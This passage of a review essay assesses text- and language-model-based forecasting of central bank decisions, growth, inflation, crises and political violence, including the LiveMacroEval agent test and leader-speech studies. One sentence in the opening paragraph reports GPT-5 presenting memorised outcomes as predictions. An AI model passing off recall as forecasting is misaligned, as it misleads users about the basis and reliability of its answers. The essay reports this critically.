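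The models may also have remembered some of the outcomes. Neither paper gives its model's knowledge cutoff, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues put GPT-4o's at October 2023. If that applies here, the training data could have covered the first six of the 16 meetings, including all four rate rises. Always predicting no change would have been right at seven of the other ten. FedSight AI also got all eight decisions of 2018 right, but those were almost certainly covered in the model's training data. Hou and colleagues argue that their agents reason from the data supplied instead of recalling the outcome. That isn't reassuring, because in experiments by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 presented outcomes it remembered as predictions.

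Takano and colleagues set a harder test by choosing meetings around changes in policy, because long runs of the same decision are easy to predict. Their model got only one more decision right than always predicting no change would have, but it correctly predicted seven of the 15 rises and four of the 15 cuts. It never predicted a rise when the committee cut rates, or a cut when the committee raised them. Its average F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.22 for always predicting no change. The version of GPT-4o mini they used dates from July 2024, so memorized outcomes could also have helped it predict most of these decisions.

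The F1 fell to 0.39 without the Beige Book, compared with 0.46 without the last two decisions and 0.42 without the debate. The text therefore helped this model, although with 60 meetings some of these differences could be chance. But the Beige Book mostly reports what businesses say about local conditions, so this is weak evidence that policymakers' own words help. In Takano and colleagues' own counts, "no change" rose from 234 of the 420 individual predictions before the debate to 296 after it, which contradicts their conclusion that the debate made the agents less biased towards predicting no change.

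### Simulated traders

A central bank's words can move markets even when its decision surprises nobody. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) tried to predict how widely three market interest rates would swing the day after European Central Bank press conferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the transcripts of 293 press conferences from June 1998 to March 2026. For each one, it invented 30 traders with different biases, attitudes to risk and ways of interpreting the text, and forecast the three rates as each trader would. Collodel based the predictions on the spread of the 30 forecasts, averaged over ten runs.

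The predicted and actual swings had a correlation of 0.53 for two-year rates, 0.46 for ten-year rates and 0.38 for three-month rates. For simpler measures of the text, such as sentence difficulty and the number of hedging words, the correlation was at most 0.23.

A turbulent market often stays turbulent, so recent volatility is the fairer baseline. Swings in the three days before a press conference explained 25% of the variation in the swings after it. Adding the simulated traders raised this to 38%. But most of these press conferences took place before the model's training data ended, so the model may have learned from that data which periods were turbulent.

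Collodel therefore tested the ten press conferences since January 2025 separately and found a correlation of 0.43. That figure is based on 30 data points, three interest rates for each press conference, and combining the rates probably inflates the correlation. Long-term rates usually swing more than short-term ones, and the simulated traders disagree more about them, so some correlation would appear even if the model couldn't tell a calm press conference from an unsettling one. The model also can't foresee outside events. In March 2026 rates swung much more than it predicted, mainly because a conflict in the Middle East suddenly escalated.

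Another concern is that the model invents the traders after reading the transcript, so it could label a text as confusing and spread out the forecasts to match, without simulating anyone. Collodel checked this on 30 press conferences by having the model create the traders before reading the transcript. The new measure ranked the press conferences much as before for three-month and two-year rates (correlations of 0.82 and 0.75), but less so for ten-year rates (0.53).

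Collodel considers recent volatility a useful baseline when the only goal is to predict volatility. The advantage of the simulation is that a central bank can run it on a draft and reword a passage that traders might interpret in conflicting ways.

### Forecasting a range of growth

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) tests whether FOMC minutes improve forecasts of US economic growth over the following year. Instead of forecasting a single figure, the study estimates percentiles of possible growth rates. If the forecast 10th percentile is 0%, there should be a 10% chance that growth is below zero.

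A forecast percentile needs its own measure of error. Let q be the forecast, y the actual growth rate and τ the percentile written as a fraction, such as 0.1 for the 10th. The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

τ × (y − q) if growth is at or above the forecast

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if growth is below it

Suppose the forecast for the 10th percentile of growth is 0%. If growth turns out to be 2%, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If growth is −2%, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The larger penalty discourages forecasters from setting the 10th percentile too high, and the smaller one from setting it too low. Over many forecasts, the average loss is lowest when growth falls below the forecast 10% of the time. At the median, or 50th percentile, the loss is half the size of the miss in either direction.

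Ortiz and Rodrigo averaged this loss over 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. They made 70 quarterly forecasts of average growth over the next four quarters, for periods ending between late 2008 and early 2026. Their benchmark used current growth and 123 public data series on output, prices, credit and markets. An ordinary regression on so many series would mostly fit noise, so they used a version that shrinks their coefficients towards zero. They then added measures from the minutes, one at a time, using only the minutes of meetings held in the previous quarter.

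To avoid picking out a lucky result afterwards, Ortiz and Rodrigo recorded their design and two main tests before they generated any forecasts.

### How the hidden-dissent index works

FOMC members often argue against a decision in the meeting but then vote for it to present a united front, so the vote hides much of their disagreement. To measure this disagreement, Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang trained a neural network to recognise the language of formal dissents, in which members vote against the majority. They then used it to score the minutes of every meeting since 1994, which produced a text index rather than a direct forecast. A high score means that the discussion resembles the language of dissent, even if the vote was unanimous.

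The table shows how much the index and other measures reduced the quantile loss. A negative number means the forecast got worse. "Lower part" covers the 5th to 25th percentiles, "centre" the 30th to 70th and "upper part" the 75th to 95th.

| Measure added to the benchmark | Whole range | Lower part | Centre | Upper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden dissent | 4.1% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| Share of paragraphs in which groups of participants hold different views | 3.5% | −5.9% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
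| Committee's stated balance of risks to growth | 1.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Share of the discussion about growth | −1.9% | −1.8% | −1.9% | −1.9% |
| Policy justified as insurance against unlikely bad outcomes | −2.4% | −5.4% | −1.7% | −1.3% |
| Length of the minutes | −1.0% | −3.7% | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| Hidden dissent, with financial conditions also in the benchmark | 5.9% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

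Hidden dissent improved the forecast in 53 of the 70 quarters, but the improvement was small in practical terms. At the centre of the forecast range, the average loss fell by about 0.04, equivalent to bringing the forecast roughly 0.08 percentage points closer to actual growth. The small gain from the committee's stated balance of risks could easily be chance.

The index was much less useful for warning of a bad year. It did not improve forecasts of the lower part of the range until Ortiz and Rodrigo added an index of financial conditions, such as the cost and availability of credit, to the benchmark. Even then, it clearly improved them only at the 20th and 25th percentiles. At the 5th percentile, where a severe recession would fall, it made the forecast slightly worse.

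### What the disagreement added to other forecasts

The index also added value, in the sense used earlier, to existing forecasts. It reduced the loss at the centre of the range by 12.6% when the benchmark included the median forecast from a survey of professional forecasters. The reduction was 13.6%, over the 50 quarters available, when the benchmark included the forecasts of Federal Reserve staff, which stay secret for five years. The improvement didn't clearly extend to the lower part of the range, where the gain over the professional forecasters could be chance and half of it came from a single period in 2008.

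The index helped because professional forecasters' errors varied with hidden dissent. They overestimated growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points when hidden dissent was below its median, and underestimated it by 0.5 points when dissent was above the median. So if they expect 2% growth and the minutes show a lot of hidden disagreement, the better forecast is somewhat more than 2%. Ortiz and Rodrigo suggest that the members disagreed about how to interpret the same public data, but they can't explain why this should predict stronger growth.

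The committee's published growth projections did not improve the forecasts. Hidden dissent still reduced the loss at the centre by 7.6% when the benchmark included them, but that result depends on projections going back to 1983. With only the projections published since 2007, the gain over the 45 quarters from 2015 shrank to 0.6%. Ortiz and Rodrigo attribute this to the short history, which makes it hard to estimate how much weight to give the projections.

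The results also call for caution because the 70 forecasts cover overlapping years and contain only about as much information as 20 independent ones. After correction for testing several measures, the two main results have p-values of 0.048 and 0.045, just below the usual 5% limit. The gain also disappeared when Ortiz and Rodrigo shrank the index's coefficient as heavily as those of the 123 series. They argue that this much shrinkage would remove the effect of almost any single measure. In simpler regressions without shrinkage, the gain at the centre of the range was still 5.5%, which supports their argument for that part.

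It is also unclear whether disagreement in general has this effect, or only whatever this index measures. Another measure of disagreement, based on words such as "a few" and "most", made the forecast worse. Most of the gain from the table's measure of differing views disappeared when the benchmark made fuller use of the public data. Ortiz and Rodrigo used a language model to extract that measure, and another to detect when the committee was justifying policy as insurance. They didn't test whether a language model could make a better forecast directly from the minutes.

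The version of the index based on minutes is meant to approximate disagreement in the transcripts. Yet over the 41 quarters for which both were available, it improved the forecasts by 3.8%, while disagreement in the transcripts made them worse. Ortiz and Rodrigo infer that the useful information lies in what the committee chooses to record. That is possible, but the version based on minutes may also have done better by luck, since it was only meant to approximate the transcripts.

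Finally, these forecasts were made after the fact. Tsang and Yang published their index in 2025, so nobody could have used it during most of the test period. The network may also have been trained on meetings later than some of those it scored, although it was not trained to predict growth, which limits how much the later meetings could have improved the forecasts. Forecasts recorded from now on would be a stronger test.

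The evidence so far suggests that someone forecasting growth should read the minutes for signs of disagreement instead of relying on the committee's stated conclusions, which professional forecasters already know. Traders may have overlooked the disagreement, since an unusually high or low score moved the two-year Treasury yield by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on the day the minutes came out. The index did not improve forecasts of inflation.

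Newspaper reports about a central bank can also improve forecasts. In *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues (2026) found that the tone of more than 50,000 Canadian articles helped to predict growth and inflation. But the articles combine the central bank's words with economic news and journalists' own choices, so the finding doesn't show that what policymakers said improved the forecasts.

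### When the committee changes how it communicates

A forecasting method built on old minutes may fail if the committee starts to speak or write differently. The Federal Reserve's committee did so after members learned in late 1993 that their transcripts would be published. Ortiz and Rodrigo report that expressed disagreement then fell by almost half in the transcripts and by more in the minutes. A disagreement score that was ordinary in 1990 would therefore have been unusually high a few years later.

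At Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chairman, in June 2026, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee cut its statement to 132 words, from 341 in April, and removed any hints about its next move. Warsh submitted no interest-rate projection of his own, as Saphir reports in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (2026). He also began a review of the Fed's projections, minutes, transcripts and press conferences, with recommendations due by the end of the year, according to American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'*.

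If policymakers give fewer hints, investors may find decisions harder to predict. Rugaber recalls that the committee announced a rate rise in its first post-meeting statement, in February 1994, which surprised investors, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day. A language model would have more room to improve on market prices if they were less accurate, but it would also have less text to work with.

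## Economic surprises and downturns: executives, news and market information

Researchers who want to forecast growth, inflation or unemployment from text look beyond central banks to other sources, including company executives, newspapers and surveys.

### What counts as a shock

An economic shock is the part of an outcome that the consensus forecast missed, so text can help forecast a shock only where economists overlook that text or give it the wrong weight.

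Estimating the risk of a downturn is different from forecasting average growth. If the economy has a 30% chance of shrinking by 2% and a 70% chance of growing by 3%, the average outcome is growth of 1.5%. An economist who publishes that average may agree completely with one who warns of a 30% chance of recession. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that from 1970 to 2016, the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for growth three quarters ahead was never negative. Those forecasts therefore missed every fall in output, but this could have happened even if the economists had judged the risks well.

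Detecting a downturn early, as a nowcast can, is easier than either, because output may fall for months before the official figures show it.

### Sixteen indicators, estimated every hour

LiveMacroEval, a live test by Zhao and colleagues, covers surprises and early detection. Four agents, built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3, searched the web and estimated each of sixteen US indicators every hour. They started in the last week of the month being estimated and stopped at the official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026.

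Errors on different indicators are hard to add up, because some are in percentage points and others in thousands of houses. The researchers therefore weighted each surprise by its usual effect on share prices. Using releases from 2010 to October 2025, they measured how S&P 500 futures moved between five minutes before a release and thirty minutes after it. When consumer price inflation was one standard deviation above the consensus, for example, shares fell by about 0.11%. An agent that expects such a surprise is in effect predicting that fall, and the test compares the prediction with what shares actually did:

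score = (C − M) ÷ (C + M)

M is the sum of the agent's squared errors, and C is the sum for the consensus, which always implies no move.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 |
| Professional consensus | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
| Simple time-series model | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5 effectively tied with the consensus. Its squared error was only 0.8% lower, and its score falls to −0.017 if the comparison uses forecasts from the day before each release. The published margins of error include uncertainty about how surprises move share prices, but not uncertainty from which releases were sampled. Because there were only a few releases of each indicator, a different six-month period could easily have produced a different ranking. On a smaller set of releases in July and August 2026, GPT-5 scored −0.118.

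The test is also narrower than it looks, because four of the sixteen indicators carry 79% of the total weight, including a third for consumer price inflation.

Results varied by subject. GPT-5 beat the consensus on production (+0.057) and Qwen3-235B beat it on housing (+0.060), perhaps because new weekly data, such as mortgage applications, kept arriving before the release. Scores on the labour market were close to zero. The agents did worst on prices and consumer spending, where there was often little surprise to forecast. For example, the consensus for consumer price inflation was within 0.1 percentage points of the official figure in four months out of five.

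### The surprises the agents missed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the largest error on growth. Its last estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 4.24%, when the consensus was 2.8%. The official figure was 1.4%. The estimate was about 1.4 points above the consensus and actual growth was 1.4 points below it, so anyone using the model to look for a shock would have expected one in the wrong direction.

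All four agents also missed the sharpest monthly reversals:

| Change on the previous month | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4% | −0.5% | +1.7% |
| Consensus | −1.2% | +0.1% | +1.4% |
| GPT-5 | −0.50% | +0.30% | +0.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25% | +0.19% | +0.60% |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50% | +0.20% | +0.60% |
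| Qwen3-80B | +0.89% | +0.15% | +0.60% |

In all three cases, the consensus forecast was closer to the actual outcome than any agent's forecast. The agents had stayed too close to recent trends. Zhao and colleagues chose these cases as the clearest failures, so they aren't typical, but most people who ask for a warning have sudden reversals like these in mind.

The models could quickly detect a change that had already happened. On 8 April 2026, two days before the March inflation figure came out, a report showed that US petrol stocks had fallen more than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes containing warnings of higher inflation. GPT-5 raised its estimate from about 2.7% to about 3% that day, and its final estimate of 3.3% matched the official figure. Qwen3-80B, which could have found the same documents, stayed at 2.7%. The report and the minutes came out within hours of each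 other, so we can't tell how much the policymakers' words contributed to GPT-5's revision.

GPT-5's written explanations suggest that what the main actors said was a small part of its evidence. In a sample from summer 2026, 62% of its citations were to official statistical sources. That includes 6 percentage points from the Federal Reserve's website, which publishes minutes and speeches as well as production figures. LiveMacroEval therefore mainly tests how well a model works with data.

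### Did the agents copy the consensus?

An agent could tie with the consensus by finding it online and repeating it. Zhao and colleagues looked for three signs of this. If the agents were copying, their estimates would converge on the consensus as the release approached, but their final estimates were typically 0.42 standard deviations away, measured against the usual size of a surprise, and the gap didn't shrink over time. Their estimates would also change when the published forecasts did, but the daily changes in the two had a typical correlation of only 0.11, and half of the correlations were negative. Finally, GPT-5's largest revisions did not cluster around the regional Federal Reserve banks' nowcast updates.

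These tests make plain copying unlikely, but an agent could still have read the consensus and adjusted it. The researchers argue that the agents couldn't retrieve the consensus directly because Bloomberg sells it by subscription. But they took the Bloomberg consensus for their July and August follow-up from the economic calendar on Investing.com, a website GPT-5 cited as a source that summer.

### Thousands of bets on a few outcomes

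The second measure in LiveMacroEval is simulated betting on Polymarket, where traders buy contracts on the range an official figure will fall in. Every hour, each agent staked $1 on the range that contained its latest estimate. If the contract cost 11 cents, a correct bet returned about $9.

All four agents made money from bets about growth in the first quarter of 2026. Three of them did better than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though the New York Fed's nowcast did best. GPT-5 placed 1,423 of these bets in one period, but a single official figure settled them all, so they are evidence from only one event.

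Two monthly figures settled the bets on inflation. The Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 92% and the consensus 44%, while GPT-5 lost 40% and Claude lost 72%. On unemployment, Claude did best and the consensus lost every bet. Such large swings between indicators are to be expected in a test with so few outcomes. GPT-5's final estimate for March inflation was exactly right, but it lost about $87 of the $128 it staked on that figure because many of its earlier estimates were too low.

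### When to disagree with the consensus

In the July and August follow-up, Zhao and colleagues compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team built on the same model. In the team, one agent researched each figure, another checked it independently, and a third reconciled their estimates. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team scored +0.020.

The difference shows when it pays to depart from the consensus. Let κ be the overall size of the predicted share-price moves divided by the size of the actual moves. Let φ be the alignment between the two, which is 1 if they are perfectly proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if the predictions tend to point the wrong way. The agent's squared error, as a multiple of the consensus's, is

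1 + κ² − 2κφ

This is below 1 only if κ is less than 2φ. The team had κ = 0.10 and φ = 0.25, so its error was 0.96 times that of the consensus. The single agent made larger predictions that pointed slightly the wrong way (κ = 0.34, φ = −0.08), and its error was 1.17 times that of the consensus. Shrinking those predictions would have reduced its error but could not have brought it below that of the consensus.

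The team also got the direction of individual surprises right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single agent. These results cover only a month. The team's lead in the main score, which used share prices, could be chance, but its lead was clear on a version that used the surprises themselves.

### Expectations drawn from newspapers

Some researchers use language models to reproduce what people expect of the economy. In an early example, Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, gave GPT-3.5 a random sample of 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021. For each one, the model said whether the news would raise or lower share prices, growth, inflation and other figures, or that it was uncertain. Bybee turned the answers into an index:

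index = (increases − decreases) ÷ (increases + decreases)

If 70 articles pointed to faster growth, 50 to slower growth and the rest were unclear, the index would be (70 − 50) ÷ (70 + 50), or about 0.17.

The index for share prices had a correlation of 0.59 with the expectations of chief financial officers in a Duke University survey. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) repeated the exercise with a small open model. The correlation with professional forecasts was at least 0.4 for economic growth, but only around 0.2 for one measure of prices.

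GPT-3.5 also reproduced people's mistakes. Professional forecasters tend to revise too little when news arrives, so if they raise a growth forecast from 2% to 2.5%, the new figure is usually still too low. Bybee found the same under-reaction in the model's economic expectations. Like many investors, the model predicted further gains after share prices had risen, and returns tended to be lower after its forecasts were optimistic. The match with the surveys held for articles published after the model's training data ended, so memory doesn't fully explain it.

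A model that shares economists' errors can't correct them by agreeing with the consensus. But a forecaster who knows that the consensus forecast moves too little after news can correct for this by moving their own forecast further in the same direction.

### Imitating finance chiefs

The Duke survey, now run jointly with two Federal Reserve banks, asks finance chiefs to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 answer as a specific finance chief on a given date. The model received a profile of the person and the company, including the company's industry, sales and number of employees. If the person had answered before, the model also received up to 12 of those answers from the previous three years and its own earlier forecasts of them. It could search the web for earnings reports, interviews and analysts' comments,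 with instructions to ignore anything published after the survey date.

Compared with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025, the model's answers explained 27% of the variation. They explained 10% for people with no earlier answers and 49% for people with more than three. The researchers then removed parts of the input to see which mattered:

| What the model received | Variation explained |
|---|---|
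| Company profile and web search | 10% |
| The person's earlier answers | 31% |
| Earlier answers and profile | 36% |
| Earlier answers, profile and web search | 38% |

The model therefore relied mainly on each executive's earlier confidential survey answers. Web search, which gave it access to companies' public statements, added very little.

Graham and colleagues also averaged the answers for each quarter and compared the model with professional growth forecasts and the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. Together, the forecasts and the index explained 32% of the variation in finance chiefs' average optimism. Adding the model's answers raised this to 72%, and neither the forecasts nor the index then contributed significantly.

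The model therefore predicts something that professional forecasts and consumer sentiment miss, namely executives' optimism rather than economic growth. The comparison also favours the model, because it had access to many of the executives' earlier answers. The executives' average optimism in the previous quarter would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

In the survey of early 2020, the finance chiefs were no less optimistic than in previous quarters, and neither was the model, which was given a cutoff of 14 February. The researchers take this as a sign that the model wasn't using hindsight about the pandemic. But even a perfect imitation of the finance chiefs would have given no warning of the collapse that began a few weeks later.

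### Earnings calls and company reports as warnings

Earnings calls offer a more direct test of whether executives' words predict the economy. According to Chicago Booth Review's *A New Tool for Predicting Economic Growth* (2025), listed companies employ nearly 30% of American workers outside farming and produce more than a quarter of GDP, so their managers see much of the economy. *Harnessing Generative AI for Economic Insights* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to score managers' economic expectations in more than 120,000 call transcripts. The average score predicted growth, production and employment up to ten quarters ahead, and added predictive information to survey forecasts.

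That is a long lead, but the transcripts run only from 2006 to 2023, a span with just two recessions and about seven separate ten-quarter periods. The model may also have learned in training how the economy fared after many of the calls.

In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) reduced that problem by using an older language model trained on financial text from before 2014. The study covers 35,203 calls and predicts each company's earnings. Adding executives' prepared remarks improved the predictions on new data, even though the benchmark already used more than 300 figures about each company.

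Matera used a newer language model to rewrite the remarks to express more uncertainty while keeping the same numbers. This lowered predicted earnings by 0.41% of the share price, but predicted analyst forecasts by only 0.09%. Analysts seem to give too little weight to executives' doubts, and Matera found that they give too much to optimism. The result resembles the finding that economists overlook disagreement in the Federal Reserve's minutes. However, no executive made the rewritten remarks, so the effects are only a statistical model's predictions. They also concern single companies, and a competitor may do well in the same year that one of these companies does badly.

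*Words Matter* (Isler, 2025) forecasts the 5th percentile of the next quarter's US growth from the tone of companies' annual and quarterly reports. A program counts positive and negative words, without using a language model, and compares their shares of the text with those in the same quarter a year earlier. If negative words rise from 1% to 1.5% of a report and positive words stay level, the tone has worsened by 50%. A weekly index averages these changes, giving larger companies more weight.

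This index forecast the risk of very low growth better than the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions did, but its advantage was not reliable in the sample's three recessions. It also uses the list of words that many companies learned to avoid after 2011, which could weaken its forecasts.

Other texts can give early signs of economic change. In *Measuring Financial Sentiment to Predict Financial Instability* (2015), Nyman, Ormerod and Tuckett measured shifts between two groups of emotions in large collections of text. Their index improved the consensus forecast of US growth one quarter ahead and helped to predict two indices of financial stress. However, they developed it after the 2008 crisis, so knowledge of the crisis could have influenced its design.

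Japan's official wage figures appear with a delay of about two months, while comments from a monthly survey of managers and workers appear after about two weeks. *Wage Sentiment Indices Derived from Survey Comments via Large Language Models* (Sone, 2025) found that scores based on these comments helped predict wage growth one to three months later. The test was retrospective and used the whole period from 2000 to 2025, so it shows that the scores tend to move before wages do, but not how much they would have improved forecasts made at the time.

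### Warnings of banking crises

Conventional early-warning models for banking crises use economic figures. Some raise an alarm when an indicator passes a threshold, and others estimate the probability of a crisis from several indicators. *A systematic review of early warning systems in finance* (2023) cites a study that linked crises between 1980 and 1994 to low growth, high inflation and high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

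Many central banks publish financial-stability reports, which describe threats to banks and markets. A language model could turn these into an index of risk, but central banks have a reason to word them cautiously, because depositors who read that banks are in danger could withdraw their money and cause the crisis described in the report.

A text index would also have to improve on strong market signals. In the United States, short-term interest rates have usually risen above long-term ones before a recession, a pattern known as an inverted yield curve. Rapid growth in lending has come before many banking crises. A convincing test would add the text index to a model that includes both signals and check whether it better forecasts crises that happened after the researchers had settled their method. Isler used financial conditions as the benchmark, and Jha and colleagues used survey forecasts,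 so neither result shows whether text would improve on the yield curve and credit growth.

### Too few downturns to learn from

Even a well-designed test would have very few cases. If an index gives a warning before all three recessions in a sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from 29% to 100%.

Researchers who try many indices can also find one with a perfect record by luck. An index that gives warnings at random half the time has a one in eight chance of warning before all three recessions.

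Combining many countries gives more cases, but crises often spread across borders, so the cases may not be independent. If a forecaster's results for twenty countries with banking crises in 2008 have a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent cases under the formula for grouped questions.

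## Political crises: what leaders' own words add

Speeches should be more useful for forecasting political crises than recessions, because a president can order arrests or an invasion, but nobody decides how fast an economy grows. However, a forecaster usually knows a good deal about the country before reading a speech, such as whether it is at war and whether its government has jailed opponents before.

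Much of that background changes slowly. In *From harmony to civil war*, Worrell (2024) writes that the political scientist Jaroslav Tir has long puzzled over how Yugoslavia, where he was born, went from ethnic harmony to ethnic cleansing within a few years. The country's ethnic make-up changed little in that time, so a forecaster could not have used it alone to predict when the killing would start. Speeches change from week to week, so they might reveal the timing.

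Leaders' words might also just reflect a danger everyone can see. In this invented example, a researcher has records of 1,000 leader-years (one leader observed for one year).

| | Leader-years | With threatening language | With mass violence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country at war | 100 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Country at peace | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 30 | 17 |

Leaders' threatening language doesn't help predict mass violence here once the forecaster knows which countries are at war. In wartime the chance of mass violence is 20% whether or not the leader uses such language, and in peacetime it is 1.1% either way. Mass violence is more common in years with threatening language (10%, compared with less than 2% in years without it) only because war makes both threats and violence more common.

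### Language before wars

Psychologists scored leaders' language by hand long before language models existed. In 1977 Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock rated governments' messages in five international crises for integrative complexity, the degree to which a writer weighs several sides of an issue and connects them. Complexity was lower in the two crises that ended in war, in 1914 and 1950, than in the three that ended peacefully. In 1988 Suedfeld and Susan Bluck studied nine surprise attacks and found that the attackers' messages had become less complex beforehand.

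The 1977 study includes peaceful crises for comparison, but five cases are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. The 1988 study includes no peaceful crises, and messages may become simpler whenever a government is under stress.

*Misplaced Certainty in U.S. Presidential Rhetoric Predicts Political Violence* applies language models to presidential speeches from 1850 to 2024. Political violence tended to increase after presidents had asserted falsehoods as fact. In an experiment, exposure to excerpts of this kind from the 2024 debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump increased people's support for political violence. This is some evidence that such speech can help cause violence, although few people who express support for violence commit any.

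Hindsight may bias the historical result, because a model classifies which statements were false. If a president promised in 1860 that the Union would hold together, a model trained on accounts of the Civil War might label the promise a falsehood, and falsehoods would then seem to predict the war. The period also includes only about 35 presidencies, all in one country.

### From terrorists to heads of state

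Ebner and Whitehouse, whose pilot study appeared in the opening section, start from the "fusion-plus-threat" model, which holds that identity fusion, the feeling of being one with a group, makes people willing to fight and die for the group only when they think it is in danger. Fused people take an attack on the group personally. People who only identify with a group adopt its beliefs and customs but have less of a personal stake in its fate. Fusion can come from a sense of shared ancestry or from going through the same ordeal, as soldiers do. It doesn't have to lead to hostility, since people fused with their families don't usually hate other families.

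Ebner and Whitehouse cite studies that link fusion to violence among groups including Libyan revolutionaries and Brazilian football hooligans. They also acknowledge a study in Indonesia in which ordinary identification predicted extreme violence better than fusion did.

Ebner and Whitehouse, with a colleague, first looked for signs of fusion in terrorists' manifestos, which they compared with texts by activists and extremists who never turned to violence. The violent writers were fused with their own group, saw another group as a serious threat and endorsed violence as a defence. Ebner and Whitehouse consider each of these traits harmless alone but the combination dangerous. They began studying heads of state after noticing similar language in Vladimir Putin's speeches.

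Terrorists and presidents differ in two ways that matter for a forecast. The theory explains why people risk their own lives, but a president usually sends others to fight. Many terrorists also write a manifesto after deciding to attack, while a president gives speeches for years, mostly before any such decision.

Some leaders also use violence mainly to protect themselves, which fusion doesn't explain. Ebner and Whitehouse therefore added personality traits to their model. After interviewing 20 experts on particular violent leaders, they registered a hypothesis in 2024 that such leaders tend towards three types:

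| Type | What drives the leader | Expected violence |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissist | Resentment, and threats to the leader's own life or power | Killings of specific opponents, with a medium death toll |
| Fanatic | Fusion with the group, fear and hatred of another group, and norms that condone violence | Mass violence, with a high death toll |
| Narcissistic Fanatic | Both of the above | Genocide, with a very high death toll |

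A leader can fall between the types, which is realistic but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a leader scores halfway between Narcissist and Fanatic, either a few political murders or a massacre would seem to fit. A forecaster would need to set a rule in advance for turning the scores into a probability for each outcome.

### What the pilot study found

In the pilot, software searched the leaders' texts for words and phrases associated with each trait. The researchers then checked the matches by hand and had an AI system review them. They report statistically significant patterns that support the three types. *When Despots Become Deadly*, a conference abstract by Ebner and Whitehouse, likewise reports distinct language profiles linked to different levels of lethality.

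Neither document reports how accurately the method would classify leaders it was not developed on. The twenty leaders are divided among three types and a comparison group, an average of five per group, so moving one leader to another group could change the results considerably. The researchers are now expanding the collection to more than 120 leaders, including Putin and Kim Jong Un. They report that security agencies have already used their findings on terrorists, but an early-warning system for heads of state is still a proposal.

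Ebner and Whitehouse registered their hypothesis, so they couldn't quietly change it to fit the results. But when they wrote it, they already knew what Hitler, Stalin and Slobodan Milošević had done, and so did the experts they interviewed. The AI system that reviewed the matches probably had this information too, which can influence how a model scores a text, as with the 2007 housing article discussed earlier.

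Ebner and Whitehouse argue that explicit threats alone predict violence poorly, because leaders make threats strategically but reveal fusion and fear without meaning to. This is plausible, and even the selective government in the earlier example carried out only one in four of its threats. But the pilot did not establish the claim, and Ebner and Whitehouse don't compare forecasts based on threats with forecasts based on their own markers, so the markers could be no better at predicting violence.

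### Learning how autocrats talk

Other researchers use speeches to study democratic decline, which is more common than mass killing and often gradual. They need many labelled examples to train a model, and one way to get them with little effort is to label each speech by the speaker's country.

*Authdetect* (2025) is a classifier built in this way. Its developer took 10,568 English-language speeches given to the United Nations General Assembly between 1946 and 2022 and cut them into more than a million overlapping three-sentence passages. The developer labelled each passage with the country's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which thousands of experts rate political systems. Nobody judged whether the passages sounded authoritarian. The model learned to estimate the country's score from the text, so it recognises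 what leaders of undemocratic countries tend to say.

The developer then tested whether the model could tell leaders of autocracies from leaders of democracies in speeches given outside the UN. It correctly classified 92.5% of 3,777 speeches in one collection and 87.9% of 32,991 in another. The published error rates imply that always choosing the more common kind of leader would have been right about 62% of the time in the first collection and 77% in the second.

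The model classifies passages partly by their subject matter. Passages about God, national sacrifice and great leaders tend to score as authoritarian, and passages about sustainable development or international partnership as democratic. The model classed an American statement about freezing the assets of Afghanistan's central bank as authoritarian, and an autocratic government's tribute to the British Horseracing Board as democratic.

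Most of the model's mistakes in the first collection involved speeches by three leaders. It classed 162 speeches by leaders of democracies as authoritarian, of which 139 were by Edi Rama of Albania and 19 by Viktor Orbán of Hungary. It made the opposite mistake with 120 speeches, 101 of them by Putin. The developer regards such errors as expected and even desirable, because a democratic leader can talk like an autocrat and an autocrat can adapt a speech to foreign investors. That may be true, but no result can count against the model if its errors are also treated as evidence that it works.

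These mismatches are also the only part of the output that could give a warning, because forecasters can already look up a country's current democracy score. A useful test would check whether democracies whose leaders sound authoritarian decline more often than similar democracies whose leaders don't. The developer suggests using the model for early warning, but has tested only whether it correctly classifies speeches by the kind of regime they come from.

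### The Illiberal Speech Index

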